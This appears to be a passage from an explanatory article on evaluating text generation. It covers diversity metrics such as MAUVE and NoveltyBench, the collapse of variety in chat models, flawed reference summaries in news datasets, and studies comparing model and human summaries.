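*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses neither raters nor the model's probabilities. It uses a language model to turn thousands of human and machine texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's features. It then groups the embeddings into 500 clusters and calculates the share of human texts (P) and of machine texts (Q) in each cluster.

It then compares P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

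KL(P|R) = Σ P × log(P/R)

KL(P|R) is large when people often write kinds of text that the model rarely produces. KL(Q|R) is large when the model produces text that people rarely write. Both stay finite because R is a mixture of P and Q. Each mixture weight λ between 0 and 1 gives one point, with coordinates exp(−5 × KL(Q|R)) and exp(−5 × KL(P|R)), and MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. MAUVE is 1 if P and Q are identical.

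On MAUVE, the largest GPT-2 model scored 0.02 when it always chose the most probable word, 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking had a 0.952 correlation with human judgments of which text was more human-like. The two rankings differed by two swaps of adjacent items.

MAUVE thus ranked nucleus sampling above ordinary sampling, while HUSE had strongly penalized it. The tasks were different, and an occasional bad word does more damage in a long web text than in a headline, but the metrics also define variety differently. HUSE can detect that a model would never use a particular phrase, which MAUVE misses if the model's other texts fall into the same clusters. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that the clusters were largely responsible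 for MAUVE's success, and that they respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes. Because MAUVE pools texts across prompts, a model with one good memorized continuation per prompt could still score well.

### How varied are chat models?

More recent studies give a model the same prompt many times and compare the answers, which requires no access to the model's probabilities. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that should get different answers from different people, and sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models. A classifier grouped answers so similar that a user who had seen one would gain nothing from seeing another. It agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs (the paper's appendix says 71%), so the counts are approximate. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet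 averaged 1.76. Asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers printed in the paper.

Small models often gave more varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct answers, but a combined score shows that many were poor. The score adds up the quality of each answer that differs from all earlier ones, and later answers count less because a user may have stopped asking. On this ten-point scale, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, while the slightly larger Gemma 2 2B scored highest, at 4.63.

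Zhang, Diddee and colleagues point out that variety is not always desirable. One person asked repeatedly which car is best will give the same answer, while a crowd will name many cars. HUSE assumes that a model's answers should vary as a crowd's do.

The most widely discussed of these studies is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, sampled 50 answers to each from every model, and reported 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between the embeddings of one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

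Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar. Using the original study's answers, they found that even pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study had a usable human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers but suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots.

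Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. The study put 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, eight times each. For 20 of the categories, older psychology studies had recorded what people say first. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

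"Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree and 31% of people's. The overlap between the two sets of answers is at most 0.31 for oak plus 0.05 for everything else, so the ideal score for the models as a group would be at most 0.36, even though oak is a good answer.

### Where the variety goes

Users can reverse a lower temperature, but much of the loss of variety in current models happens in training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this loss in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. In more than 97% of comparisons, an LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories to those of the base model, which had only learned to predict text. But the variety among 16 stories on the same prompt fell by 63%. In one version of the model, almost all of the loss across 15 tasks came during instruction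 tuning, when it learned from the outputs of just two other models.

Some of the lost variety was worthless. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, just 38% of the decline in variety remained on one set of programming problems, so most of the loss there was variety in mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained.

Instruction tuning may mostly expose preferences that a model already has. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model compared time to a river in 48% of its answers, although none of the examples did. They had to repeat an implausible metaphor five to seven times before the model adopted it. Parikh found a similar pattern in a larger Olmo model. Before tuning,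 that model already ranked the other models' favorite answer above their other top answers in 68% of categories. Tuning raised the share of its answers that matched the favorite from 23% to 54%, though part of that increase came from learning to answer the question at all.

Users can recover some variety by prompting. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings became much more varied, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could be due to chance. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked better. With this method, the three models that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested roughly matched the variety of eight human writers.

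## What if the reference texts are worse than the machine's?

ROUGE-L, HUSE and MAUVE all take human-written text as the standard, so poor references can make all three unreliable. In their 2018 study, Chaganty and colleagues paid crowdworkers to check both the MS MARCO systems' answers and the dataset's reference answers. The workers judged only 73.5% of the references correct, about two percentage points more than for the best system's answers.

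The researchers checked 30 of the references that workers had rejected and agreed that about 95% of them were wrong. But in 62% of cases, at least one of the supplied paragraphs answered the question. If that share holds for all the rejected references, a perfect system could answer about 90% of the questions correctly (73.5 + 0.62 × 26.5). A system that reproduced every reference word for word would get a perfect ROUGE-L score, even though more than a quarter of its answers would be wrong.

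### References that nobody wrote as summaries

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in two standard datasets for news summarization, which together hold hundreds of thousands of articles. In CNN/Daily Mail, the references are the bullet points that the two websites ran alongside their articles. One set, for a story about a £140,000 Hermès handbag, starts with a "rare tote" and doesn't name the brand until the last sentence. Bullets like these may work next to a headline on a web page, but they are confusing when read as a paragraph.

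XSUM uses the bolded opening of each BBC article as the reference summary and the rest as the article to summarize. The opening often gives a name or figure that the rest does not repeat. The reference may then be true but unfaithful, meaning that the supplied article does not support it.

### How the summaries scored

The study covered ten language models from five developers, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that give a rough measure of a model's size. Each model summarized 100 articles per dataset, in three sentences for CNN/Daily Mail and one for XSUM. All ten did this after seeing five example articles with their reference summaries, and six OpenAI models also did it without examples. Three of those six were plain versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and three were "Instruct" versions, which had undergone instruction tuning, or further training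 to follow written instructions. For comparison, the researchers added Pegasus and BRIO, two older systems trained on the datasets' references.

Three crowdworkers rated each summary, including the references. They marked whether it was faithful, then scored its coherence (how well it held together) and its relevance (how well it picked out the important content) from 1 to 5.

| | CNN/DM faithfulness | CNN/DM coherence | CNN/DM relevance | XSUM faithfulness | XSUM coherence | XSUM relevance |
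|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Plain GPT-3 (175B), no examples | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Plain GPT-3 (175B), five examples | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 | 0.69 | 4.69 | 4.03 |
| Instruct Ada (350M), no examples | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| Instruct Ada (350M), five examples | 0.84 | 3.84 | 4.07 | 0.63 | 3.54 | 3.07 |
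| Instruct Davinci (175B), no examples | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci (175B), five examples | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, at least 14 of the 18 machine setups scored higher than the references on each quality. On XSUM, raters judged the references faithful only 37% of the time, and just one of 17 setups did worse on faithfulness or relevance.

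Learning from the XSUM references also seems to have made the models' summaries less faithful. When Instruct Davinci was shown five of them, its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77, although its coherence rose. Pegasus, which was trained on a great many, scored only 0.57. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that older systems might do much better with better training data.

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues called the references in current benchmarks "extremely low quality". In the journal version, they advise against using the references to train or test general-purpose news summarizers, but allow that they may suit their original purpose. The later wording fits the evidence better. The BBC references scored 0.37 for faithfulness mostly because each opening sentence was removed from its article and then checked against the remaining text, not because the BBC got 63% of them wrong.

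Poor references also spoil the metrics that depend on them. ROUGE-L tracked relevance fairly well on CNN/Daily Mail, but on XSUM its rank correlation with faithfulness was −0.27. With only 17 setups, that is hard to distinguish from no relationship, but ROUGE-L is clearly no use for picking out faithful summaries there. QAFactEval, which checks a summary against the article instead of a reference, reached 0.55. ROUGE-L did well on XSUM only for coherence (0.71), the one quality on which the references scored above 4.

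### Size or instruction tuning?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, not model size, was the key to summarizing without examples in the prompt. They found that Instruct Ada, with 350 million parameters, beat the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all six scores when neither had examples. The plain model often failed to follow the prompt. After summarizing the handbag story, it added the question "What is the main idea of the article?"

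With five examples, the large plain model instead beats Instruct Ada on all six scores. The large model evidently could summarize, but it needed either examples or instruction tuning to do so on request, and its size helped once it had one of them.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained these models. Zhang and colleagues inferred some details from the models' names. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) point out that the tuning of an earlier Instruct model included summarization tasks. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the benefit came from practice at summarizing, from training on people's preferences or from learning to follow instructions in general.

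Later evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and found that instruction tuning helped the Llama 3.2 models substantially but made little difference to Qwen2 and InternLM2.

### The comparison with freelance writers

To compare the best model with people who were actually trying to write summaries, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelancers through Upwork, a website for contract work. All six had experience with blog posts, product descriptions and similar writing, and had done well in a trial round. They summarized 50 articles from each dataset, with three writers per article. They earned $4 per summary, and each took about 12 to 15 minutes to write. Their instructions were to write around 50 words, as if for a newsletter.

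Length can sway raters, so Instruct Davinci had to write about 50 words as well. It kept exceeding the word limit, so the researchers asked for 25 words to get 50.

When crowdworkers rated a sample of the freelancers' summaries, the averages were 0.93 for faithfulness, 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. Instruct Davinci's were 0.98, 4.26 and 4.40. Both scored far higher than the original references. The freelancers paraphrased much more than the model. The passages they copied from the article averaged 2.07 words, compared with 12.1 for the model.

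Six raters then compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. Five were new recruits from Upwork, and the sixth had also written some of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues had expected paraphrasing to fit more information into a summary, but the raters found the freelancers' summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time. Their overall preferences were evenly split.

The freelancers' summaries also made better references. When Zhang and colleagues used them to recalculate ROUGE-L for XSUM, its correlation with faithfulness became much more positive. They describe this as an initial study, but it suggests that much of the metric's failure on XSUM came from the original references.

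### What the even split means

Simple percentages can make raters look more consistent than they are. In the first experiment, pairs of raters agreed on 81% of coherence judgments and 86% of relevance judgments, but those figures treat all scores of 3 or more as the same. If nine in ten scores are that high, two people who score at random in those proportions will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance:

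alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The six raters had an alpha of 0.32 on which summary contained more facts and only 0.07 on which was better overall, where they disagreed 93% as much as they would have by chance.

Alpha is roughly the share of the variation in judgments that comes from the summaries themselves, so a value of 0.07 corresponds to a γ of about 13 in the 2018 formula. With that much disagreement, even a perfect automatic metric could reduce the number of human judgments needed by only about 7%.

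Zhang and colleagues report that individual raters leaned consistently toward either the model or the freelancers. For example, the rater who had also been a writer paraphrased heavily but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. They call this an intriguing gap between how people write and what they like. The evidence for it is weak, because someone choosing by coin toss would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

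If the leanings are real, the even result depends heavily on who the six raters were. Replacing a rater who picks the model 70% of the time with one who picks it 30% would move the average by almost 7 points. An even split among so few people doesn't prove that the summaries were equally good. Showing that they were would require deciding in advance what difference is too small to matter, then recruiting enough raters to rule out a larger one.

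The freelancers were not news specialists either. The result supports the claim that a 2022 model could match competent commercial writers on short summaries of single articles, but it provides little evidence about how the model would compare with experienced news editors.

### What other early studies found

Goyal and colleagues had already shown that people preferred GPT-3 to older systems. They used 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022, too recent for the models to have seen in training, and asked raters to pick the best and worst of three machine summaries. By majority vote, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 was among the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, while the runners-up got 36% and 30%. Yet on the standard datasets, GPT-3 scored at least 7 points (out of 100) lower than BRIO on ROUGE-L, and on XSUM it scored 20.6 compared with BRIO's 41.0.

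The raters also disagreed with one another, unanimously choosing GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. They weren't given human-written summaries to compare, so the results show only that GPT-3 had overtaken the older models.

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) made a bolder claim in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, that most conventional summarization research was no longer necessary. Their raters preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to human ones on all five tasks, which included news, dialogue and computer code. But each task had only 50 examples and two raters, and the human summaries for news came from new web material collected in the same way as the old datasets. These were the kind of references that Zhang and colleagues had replaced with summaries by paid writers.

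The same weakness affects its counts of hallucinations, or sentences the source does not support. For summaries of several news articles at once, annotators found 62 hallucinations in the human summaries and 5 in GPT-4's. About 73% of those in the human summaries added information from outside the source rather than contradicting it. Some of these additions may have been true, like the details in the BBC's opening sentences.

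### Current models

The GPT-3 models in these studies are now outdated. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) compared human summaries with those of five much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five datasets covered Chinese novels, science, recorded talks, EU law and news. Three raters ranked the six summaries of each source, and the human summary beat each model in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence.

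For news, these overall figures are less convincing than they look, because the news dataset has no human-written summaries. Its references are lists of questions and answers that GPT-3.5 generated and people checked. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, built the dataset by collecting ten articles on each of 245 stories. GPT-3.5 then wrote questions on which the articles differed and extracted the answers.

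A smaller test avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers write 24 new summaries for the news dataset. The workers had up to two hours for each summary and were not allowed to use AI tools. On a scale from 1 to 5, the new summaries scored 0.44 higher than the average of the five models for informativeness, 0.38 higher for faithfulness, and 0.08 lower for coherence.

This is the best evidence here that people can still write better news summaries than leading models of early 2026, but 24 is a small number, and the choice of raters may have influenced the result. To qualify, candidates had to score 20 sample sets of summaries much as an expert in the field had. Only 167 of 787 passed, and the researchers later excluded raters who drifted too far from the others. The remaining raters agreed closely on the news summaries, with alphas of 0.70 to 0.78, partly because they had been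 selected this way. The writers had to meet the same criteria as the raters, which may also have favored their summaries. The result may show what people with one journalism expert's standards prefer, whereas the 2023 raters were freer to follow their own tastes.

The results also need not conflict, since the tasks were so different. The freelancers of 2023 spent about 15 minutes on one article, while the newer writers could spend two hours on ten articles and look things up. Source length seems to matter too. On science papers, where other language models were the judges, the human lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 for the shortest third of papers to 0.54 for the longest third.

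How faithful the models look depends on what counts as support. Liu and colleagues ran four automatic fact-checkers that looked for evidence outside the source, and human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. They argue that checking summaries only against the source is unfair to people, who tend to add true background, while models more often make things up. But four of their five prompts, including the one for news, told the models to add nothing. A summary that adds accurate outside facts may help the reader and still break the rules of the task.

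Errors are more common when an AI system has to find the news itself. For the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters had journalists assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs. The EBU reports that 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. It also reports that, on BBC content, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37%. These figures combine failures of search, sourcing and writing, so they are not error rates for summarizing a supplied article.

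### Machine-written references

Some researchers now use language models to write the references. Xu and colleagues did this with Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 2 70B, partly because a model can produce hundreds of summaries in a few hours. They checked the method against existing human ratings, including those from the 2023 study. ROUGE-L's correlation with relevance rose from 0.26 with the original XSUM references to 0.71 with Qwen's and 0.63 with Llama's. But its correlation with coherence fell from 0.68 to 0.50 and 0.37, respectively.

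Model-written references are reasonable for ranking small models against each other, as Xu and colleagues did. But as with human-written references, a model can score lower for improving on them. The scores may also favor models that write like Qwen or Llama, so Xu and colleagues averaged the results from two sets of references.

Huang and colleagues' question lists don't reward particular wording, because an evaluator counts how many of the listed answers a summary contains. In 2023, GPT-4's summaries covered only 37% of the answers, although raters found 96% of their sentences faithful. But this measure penalizes a summary only for omitting answers that are on the list. In a small test, the GPT-3.5 method found 65% of the answers in the articles, and the people who checked its output were meant to validate entries, not search for missing ones.
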